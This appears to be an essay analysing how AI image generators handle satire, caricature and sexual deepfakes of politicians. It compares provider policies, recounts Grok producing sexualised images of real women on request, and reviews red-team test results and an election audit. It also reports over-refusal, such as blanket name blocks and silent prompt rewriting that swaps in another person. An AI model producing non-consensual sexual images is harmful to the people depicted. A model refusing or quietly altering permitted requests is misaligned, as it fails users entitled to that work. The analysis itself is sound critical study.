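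A provider therefore can't simply copy a platform's rules into its generator. Rules about what a picture contains, such as a politician's head on a nude body or a Black politician as an ape, can be applied either when the picture is generated or when it is posted. But tagging, repeated contact and the target's objections all come after the picture is generated. A provider that tried to enforce rules about them would have to guess how each picture would be used, and it would probably refuse many harmless cartoons to stop a few harassment campaigns.

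A host also has gentler options, such as labelling a post, restricting it to adults, showing it to fewer people or restoring it after an appeal, while a generator has to decide whether to make the picture and in what form. But hosts often don't use the information they have. The councillor told Meta about the fake video, but nobody at the company looked at it until the Board asked.

A generator can refuse to make a picture before anyone has seen it. Platforms can automatically block known images by matching their fingerprints, but a user with a generator can quickly make a new version that isn't in the database. Refusing to make a sexual picture of Corvin may be the only step that prevents the harm. Most of the possible harm from the shoe picture depends on where people send it, which the host can judge much better than the generator.

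## What AI providers' written rules say

Taken literally, rules at Google, Midjourney, Anthropic and Microsoft would all forbid the drawing of Edda Corvin eating commuters' wallets, even though it is clearly not a photograph and criticises something she did in office. The companies almost certainly did not mean to ban political cartoons. The problem comes mostly from short rules against bullying, which use words such as "insulting" and "humiliate" without distinguishing a minister from a classmate.

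A loosely worded rule can do harm even if the provider never intends to enforce it literally. OpenAI trains the model that monitors its image generator to reason about content policies, and such a model may apply a broad word more widely than the people who wrote the rule would. A provider can also cite the rule when it suspends a cartoonist's account.

### Seven policies side by side

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI (2026), and the current version dates from August. Adobe (2026) last updated the guidelines for its generative tools in May. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Midjourney's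 *Community Guidelines* and Microsoft's content policy for Image Creator, its consumer image generator, are undated.

| Provider | Sexual images of real people | Non-sexual humiliation | Defamation | Realistic likeness | Satire exception | Elections | Opt-out for public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned without consent | Harassment and intimidation banned | Banned | Banned without consent if it could confuse authenticity | None | Campaigning and interference banned | Introduced in 2025 for images |
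| Google | Intimate images without consent and explicit content banned | Insulting others banned | Not mentioned | Undisclosed impersonation banned if meant to deceive | Possible on artistic or public-benefit grounds | Misleading claims banned if meant to deceive | Complaints afterwards only |
| SpaceXSI | Nudification and any sexual context banned | Not mentioned | Banned, with "false light" | Deceptive impersonation banned | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
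| Midjourney | All adult content banned | Offensive images of public figures banned | Images that could be used to defame banned | Deception banned | None | Campaign images and attempts to sway elections banned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Intimate images without consent and explicit content banned | Shaming and humiliating banned | Not named, but misleading information about a person banned | Misleading impersonation banned | Disclosed parody, in the impersonation rule only | False claims and undisclosed fakes banned | Not mentioned |
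| Microsoft Image Creator | All adult content banned | Insults and demeaning images banned | Left to the user | Harmful deception banned | None | Deceptive content banned | Not mentioned |
| Adobe | Pornography and explicit nudity banned | Banned only as an attack on a group | Not mentioned | Harmful deception banned | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If a policy doesn't mention a topic, its general ban on breaking the law or harming people may still apply. Anthropic's rules matter less for finished pictures than the other providers' rules do, because its Claude models mainly produce text and code. But a user can ask Claude for a caption, a prompt to paste into another company's image generator, or code that draws a cartoon.

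Meta's detailed rules cover what people post, not what a generator should draw for someone who keeps the picture to himself. Black Forest Labs' licence for its open-weight generator FLUX.2 [dev] leaves users to do the checking that OpenAI and Google do on their own computers. Anyone who downloads a copy therefore moderates their own images, whether they are a cartoonist or a man making nudes of Corvin.

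All seven policies in the table ban a realistic nude of Corvin, but not all for the same reason. OpenAI bans intimate content that is *non-consensual*, which follows the argument from consent. Midjourney and Adobe ban nudity no matter who is shown. A rule against nudity is easier to apply because software can detect bare skin but not permission. It also rules out paintings like *The Spear*, to which the consent argument mostly doesn't apply.

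SpaceXSI's rule goes further than most laws on sexual deepfakes. It bans altering a real person's image or likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context, whether or not the picture is realistic. Read literally, it covers the cartoon of Corvin in bed with the executive under her new fare table, and Zapiro's drawing of Jacob Zuma about to rape Lady Justice. The policy of xAI (2025), from January of that year, banned only pornographic depictions of people. The later version also names nudification and false light. Between the two versions, huge numbers of people were undressed in images made with Grok, so a broad rule is understandable, but the company could have banned nudification without also banning drawings like Zapiro's.

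Written rules help least with defamation. Whether the envelope picture defames Corvin depends on whether she took a bribe, which a generator has no way to check. A ban on defamation therefore mainly gives the provider grounds to act against the user later. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* shift the risk to the user. Microsoft doesn't promise that a picture is free of defamation or publicity claims, and the user, who may not have noticed the clause, agrees to cover the company's losses if someone sues over the picture.

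### Words that would catch a caricature

Microsoft forbids content that targets individuals with "insults, degrading or demeaning images". Every effective caricature lowers its target in the eyes of others, so the rule, read literally, covers the wallet drawing and everything Gillray drew of Pitt. The best argument against that reading is that the words appear under the heading "Bullying and harassment", next to threats and stalking, and a lawyer would normally interpret a vague term in light of the terms around it. On that interpretation, the rule concerns abuse aimed at a person and doesn't cover a cartoon about rail fares. But users shouldn't need legal training to work out whether they can caricature a minister.

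Google bans "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others", so an insult alone is enough to break the rule. Unlike the other providers in the table, Google ends by saying it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. It doesn't list satire, but a cartoon could qualify as art, and criticism of a minister could plausibly count as a public benefit.

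This exception is weak because the word "may" leaves the decision to Google. The company doesn't promise to explain its decisions, and the policy sets out no way to ask beforehand. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced the exceptions and said that the update would not change how the company enforced its rules. Presumably, Google was already tolerating some of this material, and the new sentence acknowledged that without giving users a guarantee.

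Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which describe what the company's chatbot should avoid producing, set a different threshold. They rule out *malicious* attacks, bullying, threats and suggestions that a protected group is less than human, and they treat artistic purpose as relevant context. A mild insult to a minister isn't on that list, so a user could break Google's policy by requesting a cartoon that the guidelines allow Gemini to draw.

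Midjourney's rule is the most striking because it singles out public figures, even though American and European judges give them less protection from ridicule than private people. Its examples of offensive content include "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". Other clauses would prohibit much of the older satirical tradition too. The guidelines count pictures of people on toilets as adult content, which excludes both *Gargantua* and *Taking Physick*, and they forbid prompts that are "inherently disrespectful".

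Midjourney describes itself as an open-by-default community, where members come across each other's pictures, and it wants to be welcoming to as many people as possible. That is a reasonable ground for keeping out vicious political cartoons that other members would see. It is a much weaker ground for restricting pictures nobody else sees, yet the rules also cover private and hidden images. Midjourney also reserves the right to act against users who break only the spirit of the guidelines, so even a satirist who complied with every clause could still face action.

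Anthropic forbids users to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". Satirists regularly shame people, as do harsh newspaper editorials about corrupt ministers. Anthropic is the only one of the seven providers to exempt satire by name, but the exemption is part of its rule on impersonation and covers clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It helps someone who writes a mock speech by Corvin and labels it, but it doesn't help with the shoe picture because it doesn't extend to the ban on humiliation. A separate clause against criticising people's bodies for their size or shape would cover jokes about a president's pot belly.

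The SpaceXSI policy forbids depicting a person "in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". In ordinary English, every invented scene portrays its subject in a false light, including the drawing of Corvin eating a wallet. In American law, the phrase is much narrower. *False light* is a wrong close to defamation, and it concerns publicity that gives people a false and highly offensive impression of someone. A picture that nobody could take as fact doesn't give that impression, so under the legal meaning the clause forbids the envelope picture but not the wallet drawing. A lawyer probably wrote the clause with the legal meaning in mind, but most of the people bound by it won't know that the phrase has a legal meaning.

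Adobe's guidelines would allow most caricature. They ban content that attacks or dehumanises a group because of race, religion, disability or similar traits, but they contain no rule against insulting an individual. They also prohibit violations of publicity rights, which include control over the use of one's likeness and vary greatly from place to place. Like Meta's rules, the guidelines would probably allow an image of a donkey with a minister's face but not the clip of the Obamas as apes.

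### "In ways that could confuse authenticity"

OpenAI's clause on likenesses comes closest to separating mockery from deception. It bars using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so a picture made without consent breaks the rule only if somebody might take it for genuine. The clause therefore allows the wallet drawing and the watercolour shoe picture but not the envelope picture. No minister will agree to a picture of herself taking a bribe, so in practice the clause bans believable fakes of politicians.

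The word "could" is hard to apply because a picture can lose its caption when somebody reposts it. The policy doesn't say whether OpenAI should consider only how the picture will look when the user first posts it, or also what might happen after any amount of cropping and blurring. A lifelike Corvin devouring a two-metre wallet easily passes the first test, but hardly any photorealistic satire would pass the second. The first test seems better for scenes that are absurd in themselves, since cropping won't make a two-metre wallet believable. OpenAI has good reason to worry about reposting when a scene is plausible and depends entirely on its caption.

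OpenAI's 2022 usage policy counted mocking as harassment. The current one bans harassment without defining it, so moderators have to decide what counts. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 also lists "religious satire" among the categories to protect against, though the usage policy contains no such ban. OpenAI may mean only hateful material, but the published rules don't make clear whether a user may mock a minister by parodying the visit of the Wise Men, as Gillray did with the politicians around the Prince of Wales.

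OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a third document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, whereas the usage policy covers how people should behave. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change. For example, if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the request takes priority over the default against abuse. This works because the user is the target and has agreed, so the example doesn't help when a user asks for a roast of Corvin, who hasn't agreed.

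### Campaigning and elections

Several providers restrict election content because it may deceive voters. OpenAI and Midjourney also restrict it because it is campaigning. Under OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, a commuter can generate the wallet drawing to vent her anger, but the opposition party can't generate it for a leaflet. Midjourney goes further and forbids images made "to try to influence the outcome of an election". This could also cover individuals who mock a minister in the week before a vote, since most of them would be glad to influence the result.

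These rules keep a provider from producing material for political parties and from having to judge which party's claims are fair. But they hurt small parties more, because a governing party has photographers, designers and a press office, while a new local party may have one volunteer with a laptop. A rule limited to deception, like Google's, avoids that problem, but the provider has to make harder judgements.

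Microsoft has a much stricter rule for business customers than for users of Image Creator. The April 2025 version of the Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct forbids customers to "simulate" how a politician or official looks or sounds, "even with their consent". The likeliest purpose is to protect voters, who can be misled by a flattering synthetic speech as easily as by a hostile one. The rule can't be meant to protect politicians' dignity, because a politician who has agreed to a picture has no complaint. Microsoft may also have wanted a rule that customers could follow without checking for consent. The code doesn't exempt obvious drawings, and it is unclear whether a cartoon "simulates" a minister's image.

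### OpenAI's opt-out

In 2023, OpenAI was trying to stop its image generator from drawing public figures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, an early version of the model sometimes produced public figures the user hadn't named. The company responded by having ChatGPT refuse requests for public figures, extending a list of blocked names, and adding a classifier that removed pictures of public figures after the model made them. These measures blocked images based on who they showed, so they applied to a respectful portrait of Corvin as much as to the bedroom picture.

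When OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, its restrictions on depicting adult public figures began to depend on the content of the image. It allowed these depictions under the same safeguards as edits of realistic photographs of anyone else, which covered erotic, hateful and violent material, among other things. Adults could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.

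Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the thinking that week in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She argued that AI labs are biased towards restriction because people can easily see the harm from a permitted picture but never see the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents. Staff had caught themselves asking whether better memes were necessary if someone might use them to hurt people. She thought the question was unfair because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against the worst case anyone can imagine.

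She gave a different reason for the opt-out. She acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are hard to separate, and said OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve special treatment. Anyone the model could depict would therefore decide for themselves whether to opt out.

Jang's case against blanket refusals is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with the opt-out, because the targets of satire are worse judges of it than lab employees are. King Louis-Philippe, for example, would have opted out of caricatures that drew him as a pear. OpenAI also bans sexual or deceptive fakes whether or not the person has opted out, so on paper the opt-out adds a ban only on pictures that the other rules allow, including harmless portraits, nonsense and fair political cartoons.

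A defender of the opt-out can answer that safeguards sometimes fail. A politician who has already found fake nudes of herself online may reasonably prefer a generator that won't draw her at all to one that is only supposed to block indecent images of her. That is a real benefit, and for her it may be worth losing a few cartoons. The opt-out would be easier to accept if it applied only to realistic images. It would still guard against most of what she fears, but it would allow the wallet drawing.

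At first, it wasn't obvious how to use the opt-out. BGR asked where the list was and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before releasing the generator to everyone. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's image guidance included an opt-out form for public figures. Neither the November 2026 usage policy nor the Images 2.5 card mentions an opt-out, so its current status is unclear.

Google instead has a complaints process, which starts after somebody has made a picture. An adult whose likeness another user has generated in the Gemini app without her consent can upload the image, prove with a selfie check that she is the person shown, and ask Google to review it. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the maker's account. The process doesn't remove the picture from the internet, and Google doesn't update complainants on the investigation. This comes far too late for a victim of a fake nude. It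 is better for satire than an opt-out, because Google reviews each picture separately and a politician can't use the process to block all future cartoons.

### Likenesses in Sora

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction with Sora, a video app it launched in autumn 2025. Through a feature OpenAI called a cameo, new users recorded their face and voice and chose who else could use them. But the app let people make videos of many celebrities and historical figures who had not consented. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop.

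About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request. The company said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but accepted that estates should have ultimate control over how people use those likenesses. These positions are hard to reconcile, because heirs with that control could block a critical documentary scene as well as the grocery-store video.

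Living celebrities had more leverage. The actor Bryan Cranston complained that users had made deepfakes of him, and on 20 October he, OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on protecting voices and likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that Sora would no longer allow videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices. Users could still make videos of dead people unless someone with authority objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, links that gap to the many videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done.

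The agencies' arguments were largely about property. United Talent Agency, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), said that using its clients' likenesses without consent, credit or compensation was exploitation. This argument makes sense for actors, who sell their performances and lose out when AI provides them for free. It fits politicians less well, because they don't sell their likenesses and their interest in controlling them competes with the public's interest in mocking them. Sora's eventual rule covered public figures in general, so politicians also received a protection that actors had won for commercial reasons.

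By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described measures to block depictions of all public figures except those who had volunteered their likeness through the "characters" feature (formerly "cameo"). Volunteers could view and delete any video that others made with their likeness, including unpublished drafts, and could switch on a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations. Caricaturists could not work on these terms, because they would need a politician's permission to start, and the politician could then see their drafts and delete their work.

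OpenAI was stricter with video than with still images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound. Those features are a fair reason to worry about deception, since a synthetic voice can make a politician appear to say things they never said, which a still picture can't. They are a less convincing reason to restrict clips that are absurd throughout, like *South Park*'s naked Trump. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026. Its safety page for the app records the closure but gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that the likeness rules had failed.

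### Midjourney and the leaders it wouldn't draw

Midjourney's best-known decisions about politicians don't appear in its guidelines. In 2022 the company blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping. Users could still generate pictures of other world leaders, and in 2023 some users made widely shared fakes of Donald Trump's arrest. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, defended the block by saying that political satire wasn't acceptable in China, and that giving people there access to the technology mattered more than letting others use it for satire.

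The argument for blocking images of Xi deserves more credit than it usually gets. Midjourney is useful for far more than politics, and losing access to it would hurt Chinese designers much more than being unable to generate Xi hurts someone in Boston. But the argument has the ugly consequence that the more harshly a government punishes mockery, the stronger its claim to be exempt from it worldwide. Censorship already protected Xi in China, and Midjourney's block extended part of its effect to people who had never lived under it.

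In March 2024, Midjourney began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US presidential election. Holz told users that he made Trump pictures himself for fun, but didn't want to spend his time policing political speech. This block is easier to defend than the one on Xi because it affected both main candidates, came when the risk of realistic fakes was greatest, and wasn't a response to threats from either man. But voters have most reason to ridicule candidates during an election, and the block applied equally to a fake arrest photograph and an oil painting of the two men as squabbling toddlers.

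Users can't learn about either block from the Midjourney guidelines, which don't name any politicians. The guidelines do warn that an input may break the rules even if the software accepts it. A satirist therefore has to find out what is allowed by trial and error, which puts her account at some risk.

### The case against blanket bans

Critics of these bans argue that they protect the powerful, since lists of blocked names contain presidents and celebrities but not village councillors. A ban on depicting officials also stops the ridicule that is easiest to justify, because officials hold power over the people mocking them. The ban most affects people without money or training. A well-funded campaign can hire an illustrator or run an open-weight model, but both are harder for a teenager who can't draw.

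The usual example is Rupublicans, an Instagram account that used Midjourney to make drag pictures of politicians opposed to LGBTQ rights. A block on politicians' names would have stopped all of these pictures. An opt-out would also have stopped them if the politicians had used it, and their opposition to LGBTQ rights might have led them to do so.

The pictures also show how much rules against offence depend on who is judging. Midjourney's current wording bans inflammatory images of public figures, and the targets would no doubt call these inflammatory. But the pictures demean a politician only if wearing drag is shameful, which the makers of the account deny. To remove them under a rule like Microsoft's, a moderator would have to adopt the targets' view of drag. OpenAI's clause uses a more neutral test, whether people could take the picture for real. They might believe a lifelike portrait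 in a modest dress but not a picture of a senator in three feet of purple feathers.

Providers can defend banning names in several ways. Midjourney describes itself in its guidelines as a small team trying to balance the needs of many users, and a ban on two names takes little work and treats both sides alike. A rule that requires judgement invites the accusation that the company lets people mock one party and protects the other. Another defence is that satirists have other tools. BGR made this argument against OpenAI's looser policy, saying that people who could draw political cartoons never needed ChatGPT. That is true of professional cartoonists, but it leaves out people who have something to say about a minister and can't draw.

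A blanket approach can also lead to absurd refusals. In November 2024, Adobe's Firefly would not generate an emoji with Donald Trump's hair. On the company's forum, wallander (2024) asked in *Refine your content policies, please* whether the software couldn't tell this from a nefarious deepfake. Another forum member answered that Adobe hadn't trained Firefly on public figures, to prevent misuse, and suggested looking elsewhere. Adobe's current guidelines don't forbid such an emoji.

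The drag pictures are a sympathetic example, but critics of bans should admit that the same freedom serves less sympathetic people. Presidents also use generators to mock protesters, and men use them to mock women who have just entered politics. A ban on depicting politicians does little about that. It wouldn't have protected Nekima Levy Armstrong, the civil rights attorney whom the White House showed in tears, because she held no office and the fake was an edit of a real photograph. A generator that refused to draw officials but accepted edits of everyone else would have stopped her from caricaturing the president while letting his staff alter her photograph.

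## What image generators have done when asked

xAI's usage policy of January 2025 banned pornographic depictions of people. By the end of that year its chatbot, Grok, was putting women in bikinis, in public, for anyone who asked. Some of those pictures may not have broken the rule, since a bikini isn't pornography, but others on Grok's separate website went much further. A written policy is therefore a poor guide to what a generator will draw. The evidence about actual behaviour comes mostly from this scandal and from tests, many of which the companies ran on their own systems.

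### The Grok flood

Grok has its own account on X. When someone posts a photograph, another user can reply with an instruction to @Grok, and the edited picture appears in the same public thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that more and more users asked Grok to undress people through December 2025. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* reports that X launched a photo-editing feature for Grok on 29 December. The feature made an already established practice easier.

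Plain requests to Grok worked, so users didn't have to trick it. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned @Grok were replies to other people's posts, and 83% of those asking appeared to be men.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, identified Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, among the women in the sexualised pictures. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in its own sample, about a third of them politicians. It collected pictures of every kind, so its count includes politicians whom Grok had not undressed, and some of those pictures may have been ordinary political jokes.

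French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, after two members of parliament raised the matter. The next day Elon Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His statement treats Grok as a neutral tool, although his companies had made and published the picture.

On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Futurism points out that subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. AI Forensics found that the share of images made for verified users rose from 22% to nearly all, and argued that X was charging for the abuse instead of ending it. Payment records could help to identify users, but they do little for the women depicted.

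Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 15 January X said it had stopped the @Grok account from making intimate images of real people. But the restriction applied only in places where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

The changes still had a large effect. About half of the pictures that AI Forensics collected in late December showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13–14 January fewer than a tenth did. Most of that drop came before X's announcement, so the company had presumably begun adding filters without saying so. If X could reduce such pictures this much in two weeks, it could probably have prevented most of them.

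AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from Grok's own website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of political figures. On 20 January, users could still make sexualised images of people with Grok.

### Why the totals differ

The two best-known estimates of the flood are 1.8 million and 3 million pictures. Both could be right, because they count different things.

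*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted about 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH estimated that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days to 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, which it classified using AI and judged to be about 65% sexualised.

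Both calculations start from similar numbers of images, so the extra two days explain little of the gap. CCDH counted women, men and children, while the Times counted only women and meant its figure as a minimum.

AI Forensics gathered 20,000 images between 25 December and 1 January but didn't estimate a total. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women. Applying that 53% to CCDH's 4.6 million images would give about 2.4 million, but most of the sample predates the peak. Minimal clothing is also a different test from sexualisation, since a fully clothed person can pose suggestively.

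CCDH didn't examine the requests behind the pictures, so its total includes invented people and users who edited photographs of themselves, as well as people who never consented. It also counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, so IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) overstates the finding when it describes three million "explicit" images. A large share of the pictures would fall outside both the American law on digital forgeries and the European ban on nudification systems, because neither covers images in which the person's intimate parts are hidden.

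### The investigations so far

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in final findings that xAI broke the country's private-sector privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards, IBTimes UK reports. xAI told the commissioner that it had since stopped users from altering people's clothing in photographs, but the commissioner answered that the company hadn't shown its measures worked.

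Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, still had its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) open at the last update, on 14 October, and had not yet issued provisional findings. It has set aside the parts about children's access to pornography and is concentrating on whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

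According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that form of generation. Ofcom's case therefore leaves out the service where Grok's pictures were most explicit and covers only X, where they were milder.

The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission's investigation was still undecided on 3 December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, although it had built the chatbot into its site. Vergnolle argues that X isn't free to leave out an integrated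 service. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over its blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*), not over Grok's images.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it had barely enforced its existing rules, and the delay in enforcing them supports her point. But AI Forensics notes that the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's website and apps, so even prompt enforcement would not have affected them. The new ban applies to the AI system itself, wherever people use it.

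So far, the lawsuits may worry the company more than the regulators do. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May 2026 that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities related to Grok, nearly four times the checkmark fine.

### What reporters found in June

In June 2026, WIRED magazine reviewed hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website. According to IBTimes UK, it found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. The material, some of it cartoonish and some photorealistic, disappeared soon after WIRED asked xAI and X about it.

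Researchers told WIRED that Grok's newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users on deepfake forums were complaining about them. But Grok keeps creations private by default, so the public links reveal little about the total number of images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters investigation in which Grok kept producing sexualised images after users said the people in them did not consent.

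WIRED tried similar requests on other companies' systems. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them. Google's Gemini refused one but fulfilled another, producing an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. A few prompts can't establish how often any of these systems fails. But the Gemini image shows why sexual humiliation is harder to catch than nudity, because a woman in a giant's fist can be fully dressed, and a cartoonist could use the same composition to show Edda Corvin in the grip of a rail company.

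Better filters at the big providers would also not affect other sources. Shultz and colleagues, who audited sexual fakes of members of the European Parliament, attribute most of the harm to small, often offshore sites.

### OpenAI's tests of its own system

Companies can look for failures before release instead of waiting for reporters to find them. OpenAI published its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026. Its staff wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, then ran them through two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0. Each attempt ended with an acceptable picture, a block, or a rule-breaking picture that the checks missed.

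| Category | Model | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Political | Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Political | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Other | Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
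| Other | Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

Both new models let fewer violations through in all three categories, but the improvement amounts to very few pictures. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category contains, but the percentages fit 193 sexual prompts and 282 political ones. If those numbers are right, Images 2.0 let through four sexual pictures and Sunburst let through one, while the number of political ones fell from three to one. OpenAI calculated that none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

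The difference between the sexual and political rows is much larger. OpenAI's checks blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts, whereas about nine in ten of the political prompts led to a picture that the automated grader accepted. The model may have toned those requests down, or the prompts may not have been very bad to begin with. More worryingly, the grader may have accepted pictures because, like the envelope picture of Corvin, they showed nothing that looked wrong. The card doesn't explain how the grader treats such pictures.

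The "other" row is the hardest to interpret, because it mixes compromising fakes of real people with religious satire. If the checks block a cartoon of a bishop pocketing the collection money, that can count as a success in the same row as blocking a fake of Corvin taking a bribe.

A fixed set of hostile prompts is useful for comparing versions of a system, since each version is tested on the same requests. It can't show how often violations reach the public, because most people don't write prompts to provoke violations, and OpenAI warns readers not to use the figures to estimate this. It also misses any kind of abuse the testers didn't think of.

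Figures from different test sets aren't comparable either. In the April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI reported that about 0.9% of the images were violations that its checks had missed. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again for the September card, the figure was 1.64%, presumably because the test had changed rather than the model.

The April card reports that Images 2.0 ended safely 99.1% of the time in its standard mode and 99.2% in its "thinking" mode, but these similar totals hide a difference in how well the checks worked. The model produced violating pictures much less often in thinking mode, but the checks missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. Anyone who found a way to make thinking mode produce more violating pictures would therefore face weaker checks than in standard mode.

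### An audit from the 2024 election

Outside researchers can test a company's internal checks without seeing them, by sending the same requests repeatedly and recording the results. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, did this for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. They collected 200 headlines about eight American politicians, from reputable and unreliable news sites, and had a language model turn each headline into two differently worded requests for a photograph. Every week they sent all 400 prompts to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, a model from Stability AI, and StarryAI, a service aimed at artists.

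StarryAI blocked none of the requests. Over the whole period, OpenAI blocked 17% and Stability AI 15%. OpenAI's rate mostly stayed between 15% and 20%, while Stability AI blocked almost nothing until about two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to roughly 64%. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the election. During those weeks, Stability AI blocked 96% of the requests that featured someone on a presidential ticket and about a third of the rest. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in Stability AI's published policy that would explain the increase.

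OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it accepted, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. For example, it changed a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail to one for a "Caucasian male politician", so the user received a picture of someone else. This made the system nearly useless for both political deepfakes and political cartoons.

Decisions on individual prompts were inconsistent. Only three prompts were blocked every week. One of them, at OpenAI, came from a headline accusing Kamala Harris of staging a coup against Joe Biden. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a request, it blocked the other only a quarter of the time. Stability AI was more consistent, at 96%. The two companies rarely blocked the same prompt.

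These results are out of date, since the companies have replaced their models and OpenAI dropped its blanket approach to public figures in 2025. The audit still shows that a one-off test can mislead, because Stability AI would have seemed permissive in mid-October and strict a week later. WIRED's June 2026 comparison could become outdated just as quickly.

The audit also can't show how these systems treated satire, because every prompt asked for a photograph and many described routine events such as speeches and rallies. When its refusal rate peaked, Stability AI was therefore refusing many requests for harmless pictures.

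### Refusing what the rules allow

Over-refusal gets much less attention than abuse and is harder to measure. A tester needs requests that look suspicious but break no rule, and someone has to judge whether the result is what the user wanted.

OpenAI measured wrongful refusals in 2025 and found that its chat model had refused some legitimate requests. The 2026 system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 report how well those systems resist hostile prompts, but not how often they refuse legitimate ones.

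The September card contains an indirect clue. In the "other" category, Flare blocked about a fifth of the prompts, compared with about a quarter for Images 2.0, and didn't let more violations through. OpenAI's statistical test suggests that the difference in blocking wasn't due to chance. Users who make a dubious request are probably less frustrated when they get an acceptable picture than when they get nothing.

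But "acceptable" means only that the picture broke no rule. A picture would count as a success even if the system had removed the satirist's joke, and so would the one that showed an anonymous politician instead of Tim Walz.

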